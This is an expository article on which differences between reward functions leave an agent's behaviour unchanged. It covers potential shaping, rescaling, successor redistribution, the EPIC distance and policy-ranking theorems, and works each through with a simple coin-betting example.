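# Reward ambiguity that remains after potential shaping and rescaling are removed

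## What potential shaping and rescaling remove from a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and these numbers alone define its task. Researchers can write the function by hand, but for many real tasks they prefer to learn it from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They then need to know how close the learned function is to the intended one.

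The numerical distance between two reward functions does not show whether they call for the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks behaviours. A reward function with very small values is numerically close to its negative, yet the two call for opposite behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use both cases in *STARC* to argue against plain numerical distance. The usual remedy is to remove differences that cannot affect behaviour before measuring distance. Common methods remove potential shaping and positive rescaling. Other harmless differences remain, and researchers disagree about which of them a comparison should also remove.

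### Rewards, policies and a game with one coin

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after each action in each state. At every step the agent takes an action a in a state s, moves to a state s', and receives the reward R(s,a,s'). Reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later reward counts for less. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards.

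A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Its expected return J is the average return over all the runs that the policy and the dynamics can produce. An optimal policy can be defined as one that maximizes J, but such a policy may still choose badly in states it never visits. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore reserve the word "optimal" for policies that take only the best actions in every state.

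In a simple game, the state is the result of the last throw of a fair coin, H or T. The agent chooses "bet" or "cash", and a new throw then determines the next state. Reward A gives 1 for a bet that lands H, 0 for a bet that lands T, and 0.3 for cash whatever the result. A bet therefore earns 0.5 on average, and cash earns 0.3. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of x per step gives a return of 10x, so always betting has an expected return of 5 and always cashing has a return of 3. The agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, so the best policy is to bet in both states.

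### Why potential shaping cancels out

Designers often add extra reward to speed up learning, for example a bonus for each step towards a goal. A poorly chosen bonus can teach the agent to collect it and neglect the task. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of bonus, called potential shaping, that never changes which policies are optimal. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s', where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state.

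The proof of its safety is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the bonuses contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. Since γ is below 1 and the potentials are finite, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, so the bonuses change the return by exactly −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, and leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

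The argument holds only if runs never end or the potential meets an extra condition where they do. For processes with terminal states, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero in those states, so that no leftover term depends on where a run stopped. They also give a more local version of the result. The Q-value is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Shaping lowers it by Φ(s) for every action, so the differences between actions in a state don't change.

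In the coin game, let Φ(H) = 1 and Φ(T) = 0, again with γ = 0.9. The table for reward A then looks rather different, because the payment now also depends on the previous throw.

| Transition | Reward A | A after shaping, last throw H | A after shaping, last throw T |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet, lands H | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| bet, lands T | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| cash, lands H | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| cash, lands T | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

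After shaping, the policy that always bets has an expected return of 4 from H, and the policy that always cashes has 2. From T, the expected returns are 5 and 3. The gap is 2 from both states, as it was before shaping.

Potential shaping can add a bonus or a penalty at single steps, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the claim, sometimes used to summarise the theorem, that a loop earns no shaping reward. In the table, each move from T to H adds 0.9 and each move from H to H subtracts 0.1. An endless run of H therefore has a discounted shaping total of −1, the same as every other run that starts from H.

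Adding the same constant c to every reward is a case of potential shaping, with a potential equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. Positive rescaling is a separate operation. It multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive constant, which preserves the order of the policies. A negative constant would reverse that order.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward other than potential shaping can make the agent's policy worse "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). The dispute over the remaining differences starts from this qualification. Someone who knows nothing about the dynamics can safely remove only shaping and rescaling. Knowing the dynamics is a further assumption, and it makes more changes to the reward harmless.

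### Classes of rewards and distances between them

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two reward functions as equivalent when a positive constant λ and a potential Φ link them by

R₂(s,a,s') = λR₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The relation is symmetric, because shaping with −Φ/λ and rescaling by 1/λ undoes the change. It is also transitive, since two such changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind. It therefore divides all reward functions into equivalence classes, which are non-overlapping groups whose members count as the same. These classes are large. The proof in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that every neighbourhood of a reward function contains a line segment of shaped copies that rank all policies in the same order as the original.

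To compare two classes, one picks a single member of each, called the canonical representative, to stand for the rest, much as ½ stands for 2/4 and 3/6. A good method for choosing it returns the same function whichever member one starts from. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, computes a representative of each reward function with the shaping removed, then compares the representatives by their correlation, which ignores scale.

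The distance is a pseudometric. Like an ordinary metric, it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, it is zero between a function and itself, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can also be zero between two different functions. A comparison of rewards needs this because A and its shaped copy in the table are different functions that should be at distance zero. The triangle inequality also helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. One can build an easier stand-in within a small distance ε of the true reward, and a learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in.

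If such a distance is zero, the two reward functions belong to the same class. A positive distance implies that they would lead to different behaviour only if the classes group together all reward functions that lead to the same behaviour.

### Two rewards that shaping cannot connect

Reward B uses the same coin but swaps the rewards for bets. It gives 1 for a bet that lands T, 0 for a bet that lands H, and still 0.3 for cash. With a fair coin, a bet again earns 0.5 on average, both after H and after T. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward at each step under B as under A, and so the same expected return J. This is a stronger form of agreement than ranking the policies in the same order.

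Still, no combination of shaping and rescaling turns A into B. Suppose one did, with rescaling constant λ > 0 and potential Φ. Cash pays 0.3 under both rewards whichever side comes up, so from a given state the shaping term must be the same whether the next state is H or T. Therefore Φ(H) = Φ(T), and the shaping term is the same constant k on all transitions. When the bet lands T, it pays 0 under A and 1 under B, so k = 1. When it lands H, it pays 1 under A and 0 under B, so λ + k = 0. Hence λ = −1, which contradicts λ > 0. A and B therefore belong to different classes, and EPIC puts them at a positive distance.

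The reason is that J averages over next states. Skalse and Abate point out that replacing any reward R(s,a,s') with its average over next states, a function of s and a alone, leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. A and B have the same averages, 0.5 for a bet and 0.3 for cash. The replacement is valid for only one set of dynamics, so Skalse and Abate keep s' in the definition when they consider several.

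A reward function for this game consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of last throw, action and next throw. Shaping can vary two of these eight degrees of freedom, one for each state's potential. Under a fair coin, the order of all policies depends on only two quantities, the average amounts by which a bet pays more than cash after H and after T. Rescaling removes their common size, leaving their signs and their ratio. The remaining four degrees of freedom affect no policy's expected return, and shaping cannot change them. Going from A to B changes only those four.

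Three kinds of difference between reward functions remain after shaping and scale are removed. Successor redistribution changes the reward of particular outcomes but keeps the average reward of each state and action the same under the given dynamics, as in the step from A to B. Reward functions can also differ on transitions that never occur, either because the dynamics give them probability zero or because they start from a state no policy can reach. Finally, an optimality-preserving change can reorder the suboptimal policies as long as it keeps exactly the same optimal actions under the given dynamics and discount rate.

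### What "the same behaviour" can mean

Whether a difference between two reward functions is harmless depends on what has to stay the same. This could be the policy ranking, which orders all policies by expected return, or only the set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) treat these as separate equivalence relations in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and note that rewards with the same ranking always have the same optimal policies.

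Two rewards can have the same optimal policy and still rank other policies differently, as a small change to the coin game shows. Let reward C equal reward A, except that cash after T gives a reward of 0.4. Betting is still the best choice in both states, so A and C have the same optimal policy. Suppose a fair throw decides the first state, and one policy bets only after H while another bets only after T. Under A, both have an expected return of 4. Under C, the policy that bets only after H has an expected return of 4.5, while the other still has 4.

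How much that matters depends on the learner. An agent that always finds an optimal policy would act identically under A and C. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues observe that practical reinforcement learning often can't guarantee reaching the best policy, and they suggest that preserving the whole order of policies may be prudent. The order among suboptimal policies matters when a learner ends with one of them.

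The third meaning uses a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the optimal Q-value and β > 0 sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. People who infer rewards from observed behaviour often assume such a policy, since real demonstrators make mistakes. The probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between Q-values, so rescaling the reward changes the policy. With β = 5, reward A makes the agent bet about 73 per cent of the time. Doubling every payment raises that to about 88 per cent, although the ranking of policies has not changed. A and B give identical softmax policies because their average payments are equal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved more generally that, under fixed dynamics, two rewards produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and successor redistribution.

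The three meanings of sameness are therefore nested, and each gives different classes of equivalent rewards. Requiring the same softmax policy is the strictest, and requiring the same optimal policies is the loosest. Accounts of the remaining ambiguity differ in which meaning they use and in whether rewards must be equivalent in one environment or in all of them. For example, A and B are equivalent in all three senses when the coin is fair, but in none of them when it lands H more than seven times in ten, because the bet is still optimal under A and the cash is now optimal under B.

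## The view that only changes harmless in every environment should be removed

Rewards A and B give every policy the same return when the coin is fair, but their optimal actions differ when the probability of H is above 0.7. Someone who doesn't know the coin's bias therefore has no grounds for treating them as the same reward. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for people in that position. They hold that a comparison should remove a difference only if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics. Potential shaping and positive rescaling meet this condition, so EPIC removes them and keeps all other differences.

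### Reasons to leave out the dynamics

People who learn a reward function usually know the states, the actions and the discount rate exactly. They can find out about the dynamics and the starting states only by acting in the environment, and both may change between training and use. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the risk with three states. The user likes X best, then Y, then Z, but the learned reward ranks Z above Y. The agent goes to X under either reward, so training doesn't reveal the error. If X later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to Z, the state the user likes least.

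"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If the agent never slips, the two have the same optimal policy, so someone who only watched trained agents could conclude that the rewards were equivalent. If the agent can slip, the optimal policies differ. Under Cliff, it is then best to walk along the top row and accept a penalty of 1, because a slip from the middle row could bring a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. EPIC can detect the difference because it can use the reward of any transition, including transitions that cannot happen in training. In a maze experiment, the distance still predicted the performance of trained agents after the researchers moved the wall.

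"Every environment" here means all dynamics and all starting distributions, with the states, actions and discount rate held fixed. The discount rate matters because shaping depends on it. A bonus of 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) cancels for an agent that discounts at 0.9. For an agent that discounts at 0.5, the part 0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s) still cancels, but 0.4Φ(s') remains as a real reward for reaching states with a high potential.

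### What the 1999 theorem proves

The claim that shaping is safe in every environment comes from a two-part theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let F be a term added to a reward.

- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential shaping, then R and R + F have the same optimal policies for every reward R and all dynamics.
- **Necessity.** If F is not potential shaping, then there are some reward R and some dynamics for which R and R + F have no optimal policy in common.

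The cancelling sum explains sufficiency. A short argument in two cases shows why necessity holds as well.

Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that it adds Δ more for one action than for another on the same move from s to s'. If both actions lead from s to s' with certainty, and a reward R gives Δ/2 more for the action that F favours less, then that action is better by Δ/2 under R and worse by Δ/2 under R + F. The difference between B and A is a term of this kind, because when the coin lands T it adds 1 to betting and nothing to taking cash. If the coin always lands T and the reward gives 0.5 more for taking cash than for betting, taking cash is the best action before this difference is added, and betting is the best action afterwards.

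Suppose that F depends only on s and s'. For any state z, we can subtract a constant from F so that F(z,z) = 0, which is harmless because constants are a form of shaping. F then adds F(x,z) to a direct move from x to z, and F(x,y) + γF(y,z) to a detour through y. If these totals were equal for every x and y, then F(x,y) would always equal F(x,z) − γF(y,z), which is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −F(s,z). So if F is not shaping, the totals differ for some x and y. One can then build an environment where the agent has only these two routes from x to z and stays in z for good, with a reward that makes the route with the smaller total better by half the difference. Adding F makes the other route better.

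The necessity proof fixes F first, then finds a reward and dynamics for which adding F changes the optimal policies. The theorem therefore concerns a designer who wants one bonus that is safe to add to any reward in any environment. It does not settle whether two given rewards must have different optimal policies in some environment when their difference is not a shaping term, because the reward used in the proof may be neither of the two. For example, doubling a reward R is the same as adding R to it, and R is usually not a shaping term. Doubling leaves R's optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics, but adding R to some other rewards would change their optimal policies.

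It therefore remains possible that two rewards which EPIC puts in different classes have the same optimal policies in every environment.

### How EPIC removes shaping

EPIC replaces each reward function R by the canonical representative

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

E is an average over random draws of S, S' and A. The user of the method chooses a distribution over states and a distribution over actions, then draws the states S and S' independently from the first and the action A from the second. The formula does not use the dynamics.

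Let M(s) be the average of R(s,A,S'), the mean reward for leaving s when the action and next state are both random. The formula then becomes R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s), minus a constant equal to γ times the average of M. The terms γM(s') − M(s) are shaping with potential M, and the constant is also shaping, so the canonical reward belongs to the same class as R.

Adding a potential Φ to the original reward changes every part of the formula, but the changes sum to zero. The symbol m denotes the average of Φ over the chosen distribution of states.

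| Part of the formula | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s',A,S')] | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| − E[R(s,A,S')] | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γE[R(S,A,S')] | γm − γ²m |

The last row depends on S and S' having the same distribution, so that Φ has the same average m over both.

Reward A and its shaped copy look very different, but they have the same canonical value for a bet that moves from H to H. With states and actions drawn uniformly, the copy's average reward is −0.15 from H and 0.85 from T, and the mean of these is 0.35. The copy's reward for the bet is 0.9, so its canonical value is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.15 − 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.6. Reward A gives 1 for the same bet and averages 0.4 from either state, so its canonical value is 1 + 0.36 − 0.4 − 0.36 = 0.6 as well.

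The distributions for states and actions are a free choice, and Gleave and colleagues prove how much the choice matters. Changing the reward of a single transition, from x to x' by action u, changes the formula's correction by at most the size of the change times (1 + γP(x)) × P(u) × P(x'), where P gives the chosen probabilities. In the coin game with uniform draws, raising one of the eight payments by 1 changes the correction by at most about 0.36. Broad distributions limit the influence of any one transition. They also avoid leaving out a state altogether, in which case its reward would have no effect on the distance.

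### The distance between A and B

Once shaping is gone, EPIC compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which states how often each transition counts. The comparison uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are positive multiples of each other, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

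If all draws in the coin game are uniform, the average payment from either state is (1 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.4 under both A and B. The corrections for s and s' therefore amount to subtracting 0.4 from every payment.

| Transition | A − 0.4 | B − 0.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet, lands H | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.24 |
| bet, lands T | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| cash, lands H | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| cash, lands T | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

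Each row occurs twice, once after H and once after T, which doesn't affect the ratio. The products sum to −0.46, and the squares in each of the two columns sum to 0.54. The correlation is therefore −0.46/0.54, or about −0.85, and the distance is about 0.96.

By this measure A and B are almost exact opposites, although every policy has the same expected return under both when the coin is fair. The distance is large because EPIC compares payments outcome by outcome, and A and B pay for opposite outcomes of a bet. Unrealistic transitions do not contribute to it, since uniform sampling matches the transitions that an agent acting at random would meet with a fair coin. Reward C differs from A only by paying 0.4 for cash after T. Its distance from A is about 0.05, although A and C rank some policies differently when the coin is fair.

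The figure of 0.96 is partly defensible if the coin's bias is unknown. If the coin lands H less than 30% of the time, cash is best under A and betting is best under B. Above 70%, the reverse holds. In between, betting is best under both. The two rewards therefore conflict over much of the range, but they agree over the middle 40%, whereas exact opposites would disagree about almost every coin.

### What a small distance guarantees

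A number like 0.96 is useful only if distance has some relation to behaviour. Gleave and colleagues supply one with an upper bound on regret, the return lost by following the wrong reward. Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. If an agent follows an optimal policy for R̂, its regret under R is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

Here D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of R over the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither of the two optimal policies meets any transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K never needs to exceed the number of transitions, which is 8 in the coin game.

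The factor of 16 comes from three steps, which contribute factors of 2, 2 and 4. When both canonical rewards are scaled to size 1, their root-mean-square difference is 2D. Their average absolute difference is therefore at most 2D, so no covered policy's return can differ between them by more than 2DK/(1 − γ). That error can count twice, by making the best policy look worse than it is and the chosen policy look better, which gives 4DK/(1 − γ). Undoing the scaling multiplies the result by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂ because the formula has four parts and none is larger than ‖R‖₂. The step from D to a root-mean-square difference requires the coverage distribution to be the same one that the canonical formula uses, with states, actions and next states drawn independently, as Skalse and colleagues explain in *STARC*.

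The constants make the bound very loose. For A and B, with K = 8 to allow for every possible coin, the bound is 16 × 8 × 0.54 × 0.96 × 10, or about 670. Payments under A lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 10. The bound therefore rules out nothing unless the distance is below about 0.014. It is useful because it guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, under any dynamics and whichever of the two rewards one uses to measure the loss. Skalse and colleagues later extended the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, and disputed its use of ‖R‖₂ as the yardstick.

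There is no matching bound in the other direction. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance could give one for arbitrary environments. They imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and claim that all policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero for any rewards. This is correct only for rewards that don't depend on the action. The coin game also moves to a random state whatever the agent does, but under A, always betting has a higher return than always cashing. Their argument still works for rewards that depend only on states, because two such rewards can be far apart and still produce no regret in that environment.

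Defenders of EPIC can accept a large distance between two rewards that produce no regret in one environment, since the rewards may conflict in others. They have more trouble defending a large distance between rewards that produce no regret in any environment.

### Two rewards that agree under all dynamics

Skalse and colleagues give such a pair. In terms of the coin game, reward R₁ gives 1 if a bet made after H lands H and a small amount ε if it lands T. Reward R₂ gives ε for H and 1 for T. Both give 0 for every other transition. They state that the two rewards rank all policies the same way for every choice of dynamics and starting states. They don't include a proof, but it takes a few lines.

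Suppose the dynamics can be anything, including a coin whose weight depends on the last throw and the agent's action, and let p be the probability that a bet after H lands H. Such a bet earns p + ε(1 − p) on average under R₁ and εp + (1 − p) under R₂. Nothing else pays, so the expected return of a policy π is this average payment times N(π), the expected discounted number of times that π bets after H. N(π) depends on the policy, the dynamics and the starting state, but not on the reward. If ε is positive, both average payments are positive for every p, so both rewards rank the policies by N(π). The argument still holds if the environment has further states to which the bet can lead for no payment. If the bet always leads to such states, every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards.

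EPIC still distinguishes the two, because no combination of shaping and rescaling can turn R₁ into R₂. Both rewards are 0 for cash after H, whichever side comes up next, so the shaping term must also be 0 in both cases. This requires γΦ(H) = Φ(H) and γΦ(T) = Φ(H), so Φ(H) = Φ(T) = 0 for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. Rescaling alone would then have to turn 1 into ε and ε into 1 with the same positive constant. This is possible only if ε = 1, in which case R₁ and R₂ are the same function.

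With uniform draws and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between R₁ and R₂ is about 0.36 for ε = 0.5. For ε = 0.1 it is about 0.70, close to the value for uncorrelated rewards, and it approaches 0.77 as ε approaches zero. These distances are large for two rewards that could never give an agent reason to act differently.

The case depends on the unusual fact that only one action in one state earns any reward. The dynamics can therefore change how much a bet is worth, but every other action still earns nothing. In effect, R₂ is a positive rescaling of R₁ by a factor that depends on the coin, from ε when a bet after H always lands H to 1/ε when it always lands T. EPIC removes a rescaling only if the factor is the same everywhere. The same proof covers any two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state, provided that both are positive for every possible outcome of that action.

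A single extra payment is enough to break the agreement. Suppose cash after H pays 0.3 under both rewards, ε = 0.1, and the agent cannot influence the coin. Betting after H is then better under R₁ if the coin lands H more than about 22 per cent of the time, and better under R₂ if it lands H less than about 78 per cent of the time. Even without the extra payment, setting ε to zero breaks the agreement. If the coin always lands H, every policy then has a return of 0 under R₂, while betting still has a positive return under R₁. Reward functions for realistic tasks usually assign reward to many things in many states, so exact agreement of this kind is probably rare among them.

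The claim that shaping and rescaling are the only changes harmless in every environment is false as a statement about pairs of rewards, but how rare the exceptions are is still an open question in this literature. Ng, Harada and Russell characterise the terms that are safe to add to every reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterise the changes that preserve the optimal policies under one set of dynamics at a time. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues give one pair of rewards that agrees under all dynamics, and they cite a test for whether two rewards rank policies alike under given dynamics. A pair agrees everywhere exactly when it passes that test for all dynamics, but none of these works turns this condition into an explicit description of all such pairs.

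The EPIC classes exactly fit another principle, which groups rewards together if they rank lotteries over whole runs from a given start in the same way, whether or not a policy in any environment could produce those lotteries. Skalse and colleagues note that shaping and positive rescaling of a reward correspond to positive affine changes of the return, meaning multiplication by a positive constant and addition of another constant. Suppose that every run's return under one reward equals λ times its return under the other, plus a number c(s₀) that depends only on where the run starts. The reward of the first step is the return of the whole run minus γ times the return of the run from the next state onwards. The first reward therefore equals λ times the second plus c(s) − γc(s'), which is shaping with Φ = −c. In expected-utility theory, positive affine changes are exactly the changes to a utility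 function that preserve preferences among lotteries.

R₁ and R₂ rank some runs differently. Suppose two runs begin with a bet after H, continue with cash at every later step, and differ only in how the bet lands. The run in which it lands H has the higher return under R₁, and the run in which it lands T has the higher return under R₂. No policy can act on this disagreement, because the agent chooses the bet but the dynamics determine how it lands. A person comparing recordings of the two runs can act on it, and many methods learn rewards from such comparisons. The positive distance between R₁ and R₂ is therefore correct for checking whether a learned reward matches a person's judgements about runs, but in every environment it is misleading as a sign of how an agent will behave.

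## The view that rewards ranking all policies alike should count as the same

EPIC puts A and B far apart, which suits a user who doesn't know the dynamics, but a user who knows them can treat more differences as harmless. Skalse, Abate and their co-authors hold that two rewards should count as the same in a given environment if they rank all policies the same way there. Only potential shaping, positive rescaling and successor redistribution preserve this ranking.

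### Moving reward between the outcomes of an action

Let τ(s'|s,a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s'. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by successor redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

Σ τ(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s') = Σ τ(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s'),

where both sums run over all next states s'. Each side is the average reward for taking a in s. The reward for one outcome can therefore go up if the reward for another goes down, in proportion to their probabilities. Skalse and Abate add that the reward of a transition with probability zero can change by any amount, since it has no weight in the average.

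The step from A to B takes 1 from a bet that lands H and gives 1 to a bet that lands T. With a fair coin this is a successor redistribution, because the two outcomes are equally likely. If the coin lands H 60 per cent of the time, a successor redistribution that takes 1 from H must give 1.5 to T, and the step from A to B would lower the average reward for a bet from 0.6 to 0.4.

Redistribution preserves expected returns but can change how much returns vary. Let reward D give 0.5 for every bet, however the coin lands, and 0.3 for cash. D has the same averages as A, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Always betting returns exactly 5 under D, but under A its return varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.15. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to treat A and D differently, but a cautious person might. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate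 note that most work on inferring rewards from behaviour assumes a risk-neutral agent, whereas people are often sensitive to risk.

### Policies as points in a space

The proof that no other changes preserve the ranking uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy π is a list with one number for each state and action:

d(s,a) = Σ γ^t P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards. Each entry is the expected number of times that the policy takes a in s, with later times counting for less. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

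Write R̄(s,a) for the average reward of taking a in s. The expected return is then

J(π) = Σ d(s,a) R̄(s,a),

with the sum over all states and actions. The policy and the dynamics determine d, and the reward and the dynamics determine R̄. The return is linear in both.

In the coin game, suppose a fair throw decides the first state, and a policy bets with probability x after H and y after T. Each state then has a total weight of 5, so the occupancy measure is 5x for betting after H, 5(1 − x) for cashing after H, 5y for betting after T and 5(1 − y) for cashing after T. The policies form a square, with x and y each running from 0 to 1. Multiplying the occupancy measure by the average rewards gives the following returns.

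| Reward | Expected return |
|---|---|
| A | 3 + x + y |
| B | 3 + x + y |
| A after shaping with Φ(H) = 1, Φ(T) = 0 | 2.5 + x + y |
| A doubled | 6 + 2x + 2y |
| C | 3.5 + x + 0.5y |

For each reward, policies with equal returns lie on parallel straight lines across the square. For the first four rewards in the table, the lines have the same slope and returns rise in the same direction, so they rank all policies alike. The lines for C have a different slope, so C orders many policies differently, although its best policy is still in the corner where x and y are both 1.

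### Why only three changes preserve the ranking

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that, for fixed dynamics and discount rate, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling and successor redistribution turns one into the other. The order of the three does not matter.

If the coin lands H 60 per cent of the time, turning A into B requires rescaling, shaping and redistribution. The average reward for a bet is 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B, and cash pays 0.3 under both. Betting therefore earns 0.3 more than cash under A and 0.1 more under B, whatever the last throw was. Dividing A by 3 and adding the constant 0.2, which is a form of shaping, gives averages of 0.4 for a bet and 0.3 for cash. These match B's averages, so redistribution can complete the change. The same method works for any coin that lands H between 30 and 70 per cent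 of the time, so A and B rank all policies alike in that range, although redistribution alone connects them only at 50 per cent.

One direction of the theorem is easy, since none of the three changes can alter the order of expected returns.

For the other direction, Skalse and Abate first show that the occupancy measures of policies that take every action with positive probability form an open region of a flat space. This space contains all the occupancy measures and has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A policy has the same number of free probabilities, |A| − 1 in each state, because the probabilities of its actions there must sum to 1. Two different policies that visit every state can't share an occupancy measure, because dividing d(s,a) by the total for s recovers the probability of a. The invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, then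 implies that the region is open, so a small enough step from any point in it, in any direction within the space, leads to the occupancy measure of another policy. In the coin game, this region is the inside of the square.

Now suppose that R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike. If we start from a policy in the open region and move in a direction along which the return under R₁ stays constant, all the policies on this path tie under R₁, so they also tie under R₂. The two returns are therefore constant along the same directions. Since both are linear, J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some constants a and b, and a must be positive because the order is the same. If all policies tie under both rewards, the two returns differ only by a constant.

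This relation between returns implies a relation between rewards. Multiplying R₁ by a and then shaping it with a potential of −b on the starting states and 0 elsewhere raises every scaled return by b. Every policy then has the same return as under R₂. The average rewards of the two can still differ, but only by amounts that sum to zero when weighted by any occupancy measure. Such differences form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. Shaping with potentials that average zero over the starting states leaves every return unchanged, so the differences it produces lie in this space. They also fill |S| − 1 dimensions, so they make up the whole space. One more round of shaping therefore makes the average rewards equal, and two rewards with equal averages differ by successor redistribution.

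The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that every state is reachable. Skalse and colleagues point out that deleting any unreachable states first satisfies the second condition.

None of the three changes depends on the starting distribution, so, as Skalse and Abate note, two rewards that rank policies the same way from one starting distribution do so from every other. The ranking itself can depend on the start. Under A, the policy that bets only after H has a return of 4.1 when the game starts from H and 3.9 when it starts from T, while the policy that bets only after T has a return of 3.9 from H and 4.1 from T. B gives the same returns as A in each case, so the two rankings change in the same way.

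The theorem does not cover comparisons between runs that start from different distributions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, for any two distributions over runs whose starting distributions differ, some potential reverses their order. In the coin game under A, for example, always betting from H returns 5 and always cashing from T returns 3. Shaping with Φ(H) = 3 and Φ(T) = 0 lowers the first return to 2 and leaves the second at 3. A person who compares recordings with different first states may therefore rank them differently under two rewards that are equivalent according to the theorem.

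Two rewards can rank policies differently and still have the same best policy. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) uses the theorem to argue that a small set of policies can serve several tasks better than a single policy. In one proof, it cites the theorem to conclude that the optimal policies of two tasks "necessarily differ". The theorem doesn't support this step, because A and C rank policies differently, yet the only optimal policy under either is to bet in both states.

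### How much of a reward function affects the ranking

A reward function on transitions consists of |S|²|A| numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Skalse and Abate calculate how many of these dimensions belong to shaping and how many to redistribution. The table's environment with 32 states and 4 actions is the same size as those in Skalse and colleagues' main experiment with random environments.

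| Part of the reward | Dimensions | Coin game | 32 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reward functions | \|S\|²\|A\| | 8 | 4,096 |
| Potential shaping | \|S\| | 2 | 32 |
| Successor redistribution | \|S\|\|A\|(\|S\| − 1) | 4 | 3,968 |
| What affects the ranking | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) | 2 | 96 |

Shaping has one dimension for each state's potential. Redistribution has |S| − 1 dimensions for each state and action, because one can freely change the rewards for all but one of the |S| next states. The change for the remaining next state, which must have nonzero probability, must then keep the average reward the same.

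The subtraction in the last row is valid only if no nonzero change to the reward is both shaping and redistribution. Suppose a change were both. As a redistribution, it would average zero for every state and action, so adding it would leave the expected return from every state unchanged. As shaping with potential Φ, it would lower the expected return from each state s by Φ(s). Φ(s) must then be 0 for every s, which makes the change zero. Any change built from shaping and redistribution therefore splits into the two parts in only one way. In the coin game, for example, shaping with Φ(H) = 1 and Φ(T) = 0 adds −0.55 on average after H and 0.45 after T, so it is not a redistribution.

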